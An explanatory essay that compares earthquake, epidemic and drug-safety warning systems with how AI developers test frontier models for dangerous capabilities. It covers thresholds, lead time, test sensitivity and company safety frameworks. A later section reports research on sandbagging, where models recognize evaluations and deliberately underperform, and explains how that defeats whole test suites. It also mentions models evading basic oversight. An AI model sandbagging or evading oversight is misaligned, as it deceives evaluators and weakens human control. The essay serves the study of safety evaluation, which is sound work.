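# What earthquake, epidemic and drug-safety warning systems can teach AI capability monitoring

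## How a warning system works, and the four compared here

A warning system detects a hazard, or the approach of one, early enough for people to act. Seismologists run such systems for earthquakes, health agencies for epidemics, and drug regulators for medicines that turn out to hurt people. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have been setting up warning systems too. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and hope to notice when a model is getting close to such an ability before it has it. The older fields have spent decades on the problems these companies face: how much notice a warning has to give, how sensitive to make the system, what harm false alarms do, and how to get from a warning to an action.

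A warning system is a chain of five links: hazard, sensor, threshold, alert and response. In a flood warning system, the hazard is a river that may spill into a town, and the sensor is a gauge upstream. The threshold is the water height, decided in advance, at which the duty officer sends a warning. The alert is the warning itself, and the response is whatever the town does next, whether that is sandbagging, evacuating or nothing. A failure at any link can make the others useless. A precise gauge doesn't help the town if the officer's message goes to a dead phone number, so the hand-off, the passage from a detected signal to a decision and a protective action, must be designed as carefully as the gauge.

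The gauge also shows why a warning system often needs two lines. If the river tops its banks at five meters, a warning sent at five meters comes too late, so the officer sends it at four. In AI evaluation, the upper line is the *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless safeguards are in place. The lower line is the *alert threshold*, and the gap between them is the *safety buffer*. The *lead time* is the time between the warning and the event it warns of. A one-meter buffer gives less lead time when the water rises faster, and it is large enough only if it leaves time to lay the sandbags.

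Whether or not the officer sends a warning, the episode can end in one of four ways:

| | The harmful event follows | No harmful event follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | Correct alert | False alert |
| **No alert** | Missed alert | Correct silence |

Lowering the alert line to three meters catches more floods but also causes more false alarms. With the same gauge, moving the line can't reduce missed floods and false alarms at the same time. The table also assumes that everyone will know afterwards whether the harmful event happened. That assumption is fair for floods, less reliable for drugs, and even less reliable for AI models.

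### Earthquakes, outbreaks and medicines

Earthquake alert systems detect earthquakes that have already begun rather than predicting them. Mostafa Mousavi, a researcher who works with Google on its Android Earthquake Alerts, explains how this works in *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives*, an interview with Harvard's earth science department. A rupture takes time to grow, and its fastest waves are usually not the destructive ones. Sensors pick up those early waves, software uses them to estimate the earthquake's size and location, and the system sends an alert over phone and internet connections, which are faster than any seismic wave. People farther from the fault can then receive the alert before the strong shaking reaches them.

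Most such systems use expensive dedicated instruments. Android's uses the accelerometers in ordinary phones, which also detect when a screen rotates. A single phone is a poor seismometer, so the system looks for the same pattern of shaking in many phones at once. This gives people a few seconds of warning, sometimes a minute or two. After two strong earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, people posted videos in which the alert sounds and the shaking begins 20 or 30 seconds later.

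Pathogen surveillance aims to detect an outbreak while it is still small. Clinics and hospitals report cases, and analysts look for more fever or pneumonia than is normal for the season. They also look for a pathogen's genetic traces in patient samples or in sewage, where an infection can show up before anyone has seen a doctor. A single unusual reading is seldom conclusive, so people have to judge whether a cluster warrants an alarm. The best-known formal alarm is the public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC, which the Director-General of the World Health Organization declares. The alarm can come well after the signal. Health authorities in Wuhan announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019, and the Director-General declared the COVID-19 emergency on January 30, 2020.

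Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harms, mainly those already on the market. It exists because trials are too small to find rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has roughly a three-in-four chance of showing no cases. So regulators and companies collect spontaneous reports and search them for patterns. In these reports, a doctor, patient or manufacturer describes a suspected reaction that nobody asked them to look for.

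They hope to find a safety signal. *Signals of adverse drug reactions communicated by pharmacovigilance stakeholders* (Sartori, Aronson and Onakpoya, 2020) uses a standard definition: information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that is likely enough to be worth checking. The evidence can be anything from a single report to a randomized trial. Some signals are purely statistical, where a reaction is reported with a drug more often than expected from the reports overall. A signal is a suspicion that later work may verify, refute or leave undecided, and an undecided signal doesn't fit in the table of four outcomes. The process can also be slow. The paper cites accounts in which health workers learned of a harm between two and twelve years after the drug's approval.

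### Testing AI models for what they could do

An early-warning evaluation is a test meant to show how close an AI model is to a capability threshold before the model reaches it. In a cyber test, for example, evaluators may give the model a practice network and see how far it can break in. Unlike an earthquake network, which records ground motion when it happens, this kind of sensor is active. Evaluators have to think of the dangerous task, build a version that is safe to run, and get the best performance they can from the model.

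The phrase "early warning" came into AI capability monitoring in 2023. Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and for the tendency to use them, and Google DeepMind announced the paper as an early warning system for novel AI risks. OpenAI used the phrase in January 2024 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. That study gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students tasks representing steps toward making a biological threat. Some participants had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students, differences too small to rule out chance. OpenAI ran the study partly to have such a test ready for stronger models.

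Other writers have borrowed ideas for overseeing AI from medicine and public health. In 2021, Peter Embi proposed "algorithmovigilance", a counterpart of pharmacovigilance for the algorithms that hospitals use. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, in *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, looked to the US Food and Drug Administration for a way to oversee general-purpose AI models. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, drew on pandemic preparedness. There are also proposals to report AI incidents the way doctors report drug reactions.

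### Google DeepMind's two kinds of level

Google DeepMind's system is the easiest to analyze because the company has documented so much of the chain. The current document is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, first published in May 2024. Most of it depends on Critical Capability Levels, Google's name for capability thresholds. To set one, Google's staff identify the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then define the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do it.

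There are five critical levels. A model reaches the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it would help people with low or medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. A second level covers help with high-impact cyberattacks. A third, which Google marks as exploratory, covers manipulating people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the lower one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

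In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of its two levels is a milder version of the weapons level. The other, "stealth and situational awareness," applies when a model understands its own deployment and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a company post that Google updated for the new version, presents the tracked levels as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

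A tracked level marks a danger in its own right, smaller than that of the critical level above it, and calls for proportionate safeguards. The warning line for a critical level is a separate alert threshold, which Google sets "marginally earlier" than the critical level. Crossing it signals that a model may reach the critical level before Google's next full assessment. Google defines alert thresholds only for critical levels.

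If an officer reads the river gauge only now and then, the alert line has to be low enough that the water cannot rise from just under it to over the banks between two readings. The gap between the alert line and the top of the banks is the safety buffer. Google uses this term but doesn't define it or say how large the buffer is, though it says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if fast progress makes the buffer inadequate. An alert threshold may draw on expert assessments and other information as well as evaluation results, so deciding whether a model has crossed it can be partly a matter of judgment. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis."

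The framework sets no fixed schedule for evaluations. Google carries out a full assessment, centered on early-warning evaluations, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It may skip this for a low-risk release, such as one to a handful of trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, it starts with a lighter check, typically after each round of post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's abilities and behavior. The check covers things like the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and sometimes includes a smaller set of the early-warning evaluations. Google does another full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the company's reasons for calling the risk acceptable.

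So the interval between full assessments depends on release plans and on judgments about what counts as a material gain, and nobody knows beforehand how much progress the buffer has to cover. Tying the assessment to outside release also suits the two AI-research levels poorly, because the danger can arise while a model is still in internal use. Google partly addresses this. It says it manages risk throughout development, it can use information about its own research speed as evidence, and it requires a review before high-risk internal use of a model that has reached one of these levels.

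Testing more often would shrink the gap between readings, but rushing can make the tests worse. Anthropic (2026), another leading developer, says in its policy history that it lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six in 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. One round had finished three days late because staff wanted more time for elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability with tools, prompting or further training. A good test every six months may well be worth more than a poor one every three, provided the buffer is wide enough for the longer wait.

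The frameworks now in use at Anthropic and OpenAI arrange the chain differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has capability thresholds but no separate alert threshold beneath them. It calls for a public Risk Report every three to six months and extra analyses when a significantly more capable or riskier model comes along. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for each kind of risk, High and Critical. It requires safeguards against misuse before release at the High level and safeguards even during development at the Critical level. The company was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

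The practice is less common beyond these companies. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, and nine, mostly the same ones, set out when evaluations should happen. xAI's policy had thresholds but no timing, while the Korean company Naver's had timing but no thresholds.

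### An event, a product, an ability

An earthquake alert goes out after the fault has slipped, when nobody can stop the waves. An outbreak is also under way when surveillance finds it, but isolation or a vaccine can still reduce how many people fall ill. A drug-safety signal concerns harm from a product already in use. Some patients have probably been hurt by the time the signal appears, and the warning is meant to protect later patients.

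An AI evaluation warns of an ability that people may never misuse. Google's lower AI-research level is an exception, because it requires that a model *has been used* to speed up AI progress. A finding that a model has reached that level is therefore more like an earthquake alert than a forecast.

The systems also differ in whether those who monitor a risk also create it. Seismologists monitor a hazard they don't create, while drug companies look for signals in their own products. Sartori and colleagues list regulators, academics, independent research groups and patients among those who can also detect drug-safety signals. In the AI frameworks, the company that builds the model also chooses the thresholds and runs or commissions most of the tests.

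The four outcomes are harder to apply to an AI alert because the "harmful event" could mean either that a model crosses the capability threshold or that somebody gets hurt. The two meanings give different scores, as a case from the summer of 2026 shows. While testing its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI decided that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that level is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, with no human help. OpenAI published the finding the next day, August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and said it had paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its tighter security rules. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, concluded that the model did meet the threshold, the first of the company's models to do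 so.

Judged against the crossing, the alert was correct. OpenAI confirmed it 25 days later, after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. Whether the alert was early is less clear, because Astra may have improved in those weeks or may have had the ability all along. If it already had the ability, the alert gave no lead time before the crossing, though it still came before OpenAI was certain. It would also still have been useful, because the model had not yet been released to the public.

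If the warning is judged by harm, its score depends on how people use Astra and how well the safeguards work. If the safeguards work perfectly, no harm follows, and anyone who counts only harms will count the warning as a false alert. Earthquake alerts avoid this problem because taking cover does not stop the shaking, so seismometers will still show whether it came.

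## What the sensors detect and what they miss

A seismometer measures the hazard itself, by recording how much the ground moves. The other fields rely on less direct signals. Epidemic monitoring uses clinic visits and sewage, drug-safety monitoring uses doctors' suspicions that a drug caused harm, and AI capability monitoring uses test tasks that stand in for a danger. All of these signals have gaps, and even the seismometer's are larger than one might expect.

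### A few good instruments or many poor ones

ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system for the US West Coast, relies on dedicated seismic stations. California's part of the network has 1,115 stations and is 95 percent complete, according to the *2026 CEEWS Business Plan* (2026) from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. The University of Washington's *With ShakeAlert installations complete, researchers explore offshore expansion* (2026) reports another 569 in Washington and Oregon. All 569 are on land, but the region's greatest hazard, the Cascadia Subduction Zone, is offshore. The network works best when an earthquake starts among its stations, so it is weakest for a Cascadia earthquake. There are a few sensors on the seafloor, but none sends data to ShakeAlert, and each needs an expensive cable.

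Good instruments also have an upper limit. UNAVCO, a consortium that runs GPS stations for earth scientists, explains that seismometers near a large earthquake can reach the top of their range in its first moments, whereas a GPS station does not, because it moves farther with the ground. Precise instruments do not rule out mistakes, either. In December 2025, ShakeAlert sent an alert for an earthquake that had not happened.

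Google's Android system instead pools readings from many ordinary phones, each of which takes part only while it is plugged in and lying still. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Real-World Accelerometer Data Quality* (2024) found that data quality depends heavily on the sensor and the phone model, and that dropping the worst data improves estimates of magnitude.

The sheer number of phones makes up for much of this. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that over three years of operation the system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month. It sent alerts in 98 countries for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more, which came to about 60 earthquakes and 18 million alerts a month. By March 2024 it had issued alerts for 1,279 events, of which only three were false, according to Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones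 into a global earthquake warning system*. Thunderstorms caused two of the false alerts, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate at once caused the third.

Three false alerts in 1,279 is an excellent record, but it only measures whether there was an earthquake. The system's worst failure was underestimating an earthquake's magnitude. On February 6, 2023, at 4:17 a.m., a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southeastern Türkiye. A magnitude 7.5 earthquake followed later that day, and together they killed more than 55,000 people. The phones detected the first earthquake within seconds, but the system initially estimated its magnitude at 4.5 and never raised the estimate above 4.9. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a 7.8 earthquake releases roughly 22,000 times as much energy as a 4.9.

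The size estimate determines who gets which alert. Google's "Be Aware" alert is an ordinary notification for light shaking, while "Take Action" fills the screen and sounds an alarm even on a silenced phone. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reported that ten million people could have received the stronger alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning. Google sent only 469 of these alerts for the first earthquake. Half a million people got the weaker alert, which was of little use to anyone asleep with their phone on Do Not Disturb. For the second earthquake, the estimate reached 6.3, and 8,158 phones got the stronger alert.

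Part of the problem was that the software used only ten seconds of data, and a very large rupture is still growing at that point. Noisy phones that reacted late made the estimate worse. Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports that Google extended the window to 30 seconds, became more selective about which phones to include, and stopped the weaker alert from vibrating the phones so that they could keep measuring. When Google re-ran the first earthquake through the new software, the magnitude estimate started at 4.6 and reached 7.4 after 24 seconds, enough to send the stronger alert to ten million phones. That is a big improvement, but Google measured it on the same earthquake that had exposed the flaw.

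A magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara, off Türkiye's northwestern coast, tested Android's alert system again in April 2025. Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, found that 560 phones within 30 kilometers of the epicenter reacted, and that they detected the earthquake before the two conventional seismic stations in the same area. About 90 percent of the people in the area of noticeable shaking could have received a timely "Be Aware" alert. But the system's magnitude estimate reached only 6.04, and this small underestimate shrank the zone for the stronger alert so much that it covered about 1 percent of the eight million people who needed it. Even for them, it came 7 to 18 seconds late. The earthquake struck shortly before 1 p.m., and Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that at night the weaker alert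 would not have woken most people.

They also call a magnitude of 6.2 a "sweet spot," large enough to matter and small enough to measure quickly. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) gives the median error of Google's first estimate as 0.25 magnitude units, down from 0.50 three years earlier. But that median mostly reflects moderate earthquakes, because they are far more common. The system is weakest at measuring the largest earthquakes, which are the most dangerous and which it has had the fewest chances to measure.

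### How many people catch it before anyone notices

A natural way to compare epidemic sensors is by how many people have caught the disease when each one detects it. Clinics report an outbreak only after people become sick enough to seek help, a doctor finds the illness odd, and somebody connects that case with others.

*Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* models how early different monitoring systems would have detected the outbreak in Wuhan. Health workers identified it after about 3,413 cases. Systematic monitoring in hospitals would have found it after 2,292, about three days sooner, and wastewater monitoring after 4,575. These counts are roughly 0.03, 0.02 and 0.04 percent of the city's population of around 11 million. Wastewater monitoring therefore isn't always the earliest to detect an outbreak. Hospital monitoring would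 have been faster for COVID-19 because the disease put enough people in hospital, but wastewater monitoring would probably be faster for an infection that spreads for months before making anyone seriously ill.

News scanning, in which people or software search media reports for signs of an outbreak, can't pick up anything until a doctor, relative or local official has noticed something and talked about it. There is no set number of infections at which this happens. News scanning can, however, get around slow official channels. ProMED, a long-running outbreak mailing list, relayed reports of the Wuhan pneumonia cases on December 30, 2019, one day before the authorities announced them. News scanning misses outbreaks in places where nobody notices them, or where people who notice are afraid to speak.

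Wastewater monitoring comes in two main forms. The cheaper one tests for particular pathogens chosen in advance. The other, metagenomic sequencing, reads whatever genetic material is in the sample, so it can in principle find a virus that nobody has seen before. Such a virus is hard to detect because almost all the genetic material in sewage comes from other sources. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues combined sequencing data from earlier studies with estimates of local infection rates. They predict that in a week when 1 percent of the population catches SARS-CoV-2, the virus accounts for between one in 4 million and one in 2.6 billion of the fragments sequenced.

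That range comes mostly from differences between sewer systems and laboratory methods, and it carries over into cost. Grimm and colleagues counted a virus as detected after 100 matching fragments and worked out the yearly cost, at one site, of catching something like SARS-CoV-2 before it had infected a given share of people:

| Source of the sewage data | Before 1% | Before 0.01% | Before 0.01%, with enrichment |
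|---|---|---|---|
| First California study | $144,000 | $1.98 million | $69,100 |
| Second California study | $271,000 | $7.87 million | $287,000 |
| Ohio study | $11.8 million | over $1 billion | no data |

In a city the size of Wuhan, 0.01 percent would be about 1,100 people, fewer than half the cases that hospital monitoring needed in the model. Detecting a virus at that level with untargeted sequencing costs millions of dollars a year at a single site, and far more if viruses are harder to detect in the local sewage. The last column shows a cheaper method, in which laboratories add chemical probes that pull out the genetic material of about 40 known respiratory viruses before sequencing. The probes make those viruses much cheaper to find but may make the system worse at finding others. AI evaluators face much the same choice, since a suite of tests for known dangers can be quite sensitive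 to those dangers but useless for detecting one that nobody thought of.

A sensor's location also affects what it detects. *Feasibility of wastewater-based detection of emergent pandemics* estimates that testing the waste from every plane arriving at Beijing's main airport would have had a 60 percent chance of finding the COVID-19 virus by January 22, 2020, by which time more than 27,000 people had caught it.

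### The reactions nobody reports

Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. The standard figure comes from a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, which *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarizes. Hazell and Shakir gathered 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked for adverse reactions directly, in hospitals and general practices, and compared what the studies found with what people had reported. The median rate of under-reporting was 94 percent, and it was still 85 percent in studies of a specific serious reaction to a particular drug.

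The underreporting rate varies too much for regulators to correct every count by multiplying it by about 17, the factor a 94 percent rate implies. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent, so six reports might represent 33 reactions or 300. An apparent difference between two drugs may be only a difference in how often doctors report reactions.

Even drug reactions too severe for any doctor to overlook often seem to go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, the skin comes away from large parts of the body, often fatally. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found 674 cases over six years, of which the national monitoring program had received reports of 4 percent. Reporting was better at one Australian hospital, where staff had reported 72 percent of severe skin reactions to medicines, but they had reported fewer than half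 of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction.

In a newer Finnish survey, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 38 percent of 132 health professionals admitted they had not always reported the reactions they suspected. But among the 55 who had never reported anything, 43 answered in effect that they had never come across a suspected reaction. Some of them may have mistaken a side effect for part of the illness. A better form or a legal duty to report can help when a doctor is too busy, but will do little if the doctor never suspects a reaction.

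### Why an AI test score is a lower bound

A regulator who receives no reports about a medicine can't conclude that it is safe, and an evaluator whose tests find no dangerous ability is in a similar position. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. If a model breaks into a practice network, evaluators know it can break into at least that one. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools, worded the task badly or stopped too soon.

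Even treating a test score as a lower bound requires some care, because the test task is a proxy. A practice network may be easier to break into than a defended company's, or it may allow a narrower range of attacks than a real attacker would try, so performance in the world could be lower or higher than the test score.

Weak elicitation can greatly lower a model's score. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. In the first published results, it exploited 5 percent of them. Another team then gave it better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Safeguards based on the first score would have been designed for a much weaker model.

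Evaluators can partly solve this problem for misuse, because they only need to find everything that an attacker could get out of the model. Unlike most attackers, they can test a version that has no safety training and so doesn't refuse, or train the model further on the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle, but doubt that current evaluations find everything an attacker could, especially if the attacker is a government with a large budget. Evaluators also lose their advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it.

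### The odds of noticing a crossing

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) turns the idea of a lower bound into a small mathematical model. It places danger on a single scale and orders tests by the level each can detect. An AI model has a true, unobserved level, *y*. Tests at or below *y* may detect the danger or miss it, while tests above *y* detect nothing because the AI model lacks those capabilities. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it never exceeds *y* and usually falls short of it.

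How far short depends on the test sensitivity, *r*(*u*). This is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level *u*, given that all the harder tests have missed. Suppose that the capability threshold is at *y\**, and that the model has already passed it. The evaluators notice if at least one test between *y\** and *y* detects something. Cut that stretch into thin slices of width d*u*. Each slice misses with probability 1 − *r*(*u*)d*u*, and the chance that all of them miss is the product of those probabilities. As the slices get thinner, the product approaches an exponential, which gives

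P(crossing noticed) = 1 − exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y\** to *y*.

If the sensitivity is 2 throughout and the model's true level is 0.5 above the threshold, the integral is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the chance of noticing is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 percent. The next table gives the chance for other distances and for tests a quarter as sensitive.

| True level above the threshold | Chance of noticing, *r* = 2 | Chance of noticing, *r* = 0.5 |
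|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% |
| 1 | 86% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 53% |

The top row matters most for early warning. Tests that target the capability threshold itself have no chance of catching a model as it crosses, and become reliable only some way beyond it. This is a good reason to set a lower alert threshold. If the alert threshold is 1.5 units below the capability threshold and the tests have a sensitivity of 2, there is a 95 percent chance that the alert has gone off by the time the model reaches the capability threshold. With the weaker tests, the chance is close to 50 percent.

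Bova and colleagues also illustrate the effect of having too few hard tests, using a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. With evenly spread tests, even the less sensitive suite had only about a one in ten chance of never detecting the crossing. They then cut the sensitivity to 0.1 for everything above level 6, to represent a lack of time or money to write harder tests. The less sensitive suite now missed the crossing 40 percent of the time. When they moved the threshold up into the poorly tested region, both suites missed the crossing more than 80 percent of the time. But if all the effort goes into the hardest tests, the estimate stays far too low until the dangerous ability has arrived.

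These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the value of *r* for any real test suite. To measure it, evaluators would need to know what their tests had missed, which they usually learn only when somebody later elicits more capability from the same model. The illustration also assumes a single scale, which is a strong assumption because a model can be good at biology and poor at hacking. It also leaves out false positives, such as a high score from a model that saw the answers in training.

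Test saturation causes the same drop in sensitivity, even without budget cuts. A test is saturated when new models all score close to full marks, so it can no longer distinguish a model slightly above its ceiling from one far above it. A seismometer has the same problem once it reaches its maximum reading. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, developers usually respond by writing harder versions of the test or finding new tasks.

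The tests that replace simple benchmarks tend to be slow and expensive. Developers can clear a weak model with a cheap benchmark by showing that it scores below an older model that was safe to release. When that no longer works, they look for bottlenecks, the skills a novice must have to carry out an attack. If the model can supply all of those skills, developers may have to have human participants attempt much of a simulated attack, with and without the model's help. Each reading therefore costs more as models get stronger, which is a problem for a system meant to take frequent readings.

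### When a model can recognize a test

Unlike the gaps described so far, the next has no close counterpart in the older fields. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that a model might recognize a test for a dangerous ability and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Their argument was theoretical, but evidence that models can do each of these things followed in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes gave wrong answers in constructed tests, and that its written reasoning suggested it did so on purpose. They also found that models misbehaved less when they showed signs of recognizing a test. The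 constructed tests show that sandbagging can happen, but not how often it distorts real assessments.

All of this can happen, even without a secret plan, if training has led a model to respond differently to inputs that look like tests than to inputs that look like normal work.

Placing a seismometer near a fault doesn't change how the fault slips, and sampling sewage doesn't change how much virus is in it, though a virus may mutate until a test no longer recognizes it. Google's phones disturbed their own measurements by vibrating, but Google could fix this because the fault was not involved. Drug safety comes closest to the AI case, since people with something to lose handle the reports. *Why are there deadly drugs?* mentions documented incidents in which companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. But this deception did not change the drug's effects, and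 an independent doctor could still examine the patient.

The difference also affects the formula for noticing a crossing, where the sensitivity at each level is conditional on the harder tests having missed. A large suite offers many separate chances to catch the problem if its tests miss for unrelated reasons. But if a model recognizes the whole suite, all the tests miss together. Estimating sensitivity one test at a time will then give a figure that is much too high, and adding more tests of the same kind won't help.

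One common reply is to train the model on the task until it shows what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart grant that this might work where people can supply good examples, such as known software flaws. It fails for abilities that no human has, because no one can supply the examples. Evaluators can also set up honeypots, situations in which a model could apparently do harm unobserved. Harmful behavior in a honeypot is informative, but a model that behaves well there may be harmless or may have recognized the setup.

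The Frontier Model Forum expects that developers will need to pay more attention to abilities that could undermine the assessments themselves. It sees promise in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, which could give evaluators a signal that doesn't depend on the model's answers. It also suggests learning from how earlier models behave in actual use, where there is no test for them to recognize. As with medicines, that evidence comes only after people have started using the product.

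## How much time a warning gives

A warning's lead time is the time the hazard takes to arrive minus the time the system takes to detect it and send the alert. Seismologists can calculate both to within a second or two for an earthquake. AI developers have to estimate both, and how fast their models improve has changed a good deal since 2025.

### Racing the waves

The waves that do most of the damage in an earthquake, called S waves, travel at about 3.5 kilometers per second. If an alert goes out *t* seconds after the rupture begins, someone *d* kilometers away gets

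lead time = *d*/3.5 − *t* seconds.

If the alert goes out after 9.7 seconds, a person 100 kilometers away has about 19 seconds to take cover, because the S waves take 28.6 seconds to travel that far. But by then the waves have already covered 34 kilometers, so the people within that distance, who usually need a warning most, get none.

Each second of delay adds 3.5 kilometers to the radius of this blind zone. When a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino in northern California in December 2024, ShakeAlert had few stations near the source. According to *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, the first estimate of the earthquake's location and size came 15 seconds after the rupture began, when the S waves had traveled about 52 kilometers. The estimated magnitude was only 5.6.

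Better instruments can shorten the delay, but only up to a point. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much warning a perfect system could give, one that knows at every instant where the rupture is and how large it has become. Even this system often has to wait to see how large an earthquake will become, because small and large earthquakes begin in the same way and it can measure only what has already happened.

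Minson and colleagues generously assume that a warning system can estimate how large an earthquake will be halfway through the rupture. In their model, a rupture lasts about 3.2 times as long for each extra unit of magnitude, so a magnitude 5 earthquake lasts about a second and a magnitude 8 about 35 seconds. Suppose someone 65 kilometers away wants an alert only if the ground will accelerate at 10 percent of gravity or more. At that distance, only an earthquake of about magnitude 8 or larger typically shakes the ground that hard. The system can't recognize a magnitude 8 until about 18 seconds after the rupture begins, which is about half a second before the S waves arrive.

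Someone 100 kilometers away who accepts alerts for light shaking, at 2 percent of gravity, gets far more warning. A magnitude of about 6.7 is enough to cause that shaking, and the system detects it after 4 seconds, leaving more than 24 seconds before the shaking arrives.

The threshold matters just as much in the case that is most favorable for a warning, a huge earthquake that starts far away and ruptures toward a city. Minson and colleagues modeled a magnitude 8 earthquake that begins off the northern California coast and runs down the San Andreas Fault to San Francisco:

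| The system alerts San Francisco when it expects | Warning before shaking of that strength |
|---|---|
| 2% of gravity (light shaking) | 48 seconds |
| 5% of gravity | 33 seconds |
| 10% of gravity | 19 seconds |
| 20% of gravity (very strong shaking) | 8 seconds |

The alert for very strong shaking can't go out until about 67 seconds into the rupture. The one for light shaking can go out at about 20 seconds, when the earthquake has reached magnitude 7. But most ruptures of this sort stop before they reach magnitude 8, so people who use the low threshold as an early warning of damage will take cover unnecessarily many times. Some of the warning time in the table is also unusable. If the system needs 2 seconds to collect data and send the alert, and a person needs 3 seconds to get under a desk, a calculated warning of less than 5 seconds is too short to use.

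Results from the magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye in 2023 support the case for low thresholds. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the earthquake with ShakeAlert's main algorithm and a dense network of stations. With alerts set to go out for weak or light shaking, some places that later shook strongly would have had 20 to 30 seconds of warning, even though the algorithm underestimated the magnitude. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that Earthquake Network, an opt-in phone app running at the time, gave up to 58 seconds of warning before strong shaking.

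In April 2025, Android's system detected the magnitude 6.2 Marmara Ereğlisi earthquake 5.31 seconds after it began and alerted more than 16 million users, according to *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*. Warning times for weak shaking ran up to 150 seconds, with a median of 56. By the formula above, a place with 56 seconds of warning is more than 200 kilometers from the rupture. Warnings near the source were shorter, and the stronger alert, as described earlier, came too late.

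### Counting cases and patients

For outbreaks, it makes more sense to measure a delay by how much cases grow in the meantime, because an outbreak has no wave front. If cases double every *T* days, they multiply by 2^(*D*/*T*) during a delay of *D* days. Suppose that people fall ill five days after infection and see a doctor three days later, and that the laboratory and the health agency need another four days, for a total delay of 12 days. If cases double every three days, they double four times before the agency reacts, and 100 cases become 1,600.

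The result depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody knows at the start of an outbreak. In the model of Wuhan described earlier, hospital monitoring would have found COVID-19 about three days sooner than health workers did, at 2,292 cases instead of 3,413. Those figures imply a doubling time of about five days, and at that pace a 12-day delay multiplies cases by about five. The formula also holds only until immunity or fear of infection slows the spread.

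A sensor that detects an outbreak at half as many cases gives one more doubling time of warning, whatever the size of the outbreak. If cases double every 3 days, detecting the outbreak when it has reached 0.01 percent of the population instead of 1 percent gains about 20 days. For the cheapest site that Grimm and colleagues studied, that improvement raised the yearly cost of sequencing sewage from $144,000 to $1.98 million. Whether the 20 days are worth the extra $1.8 million a year depends mostly on what the city would do with them.

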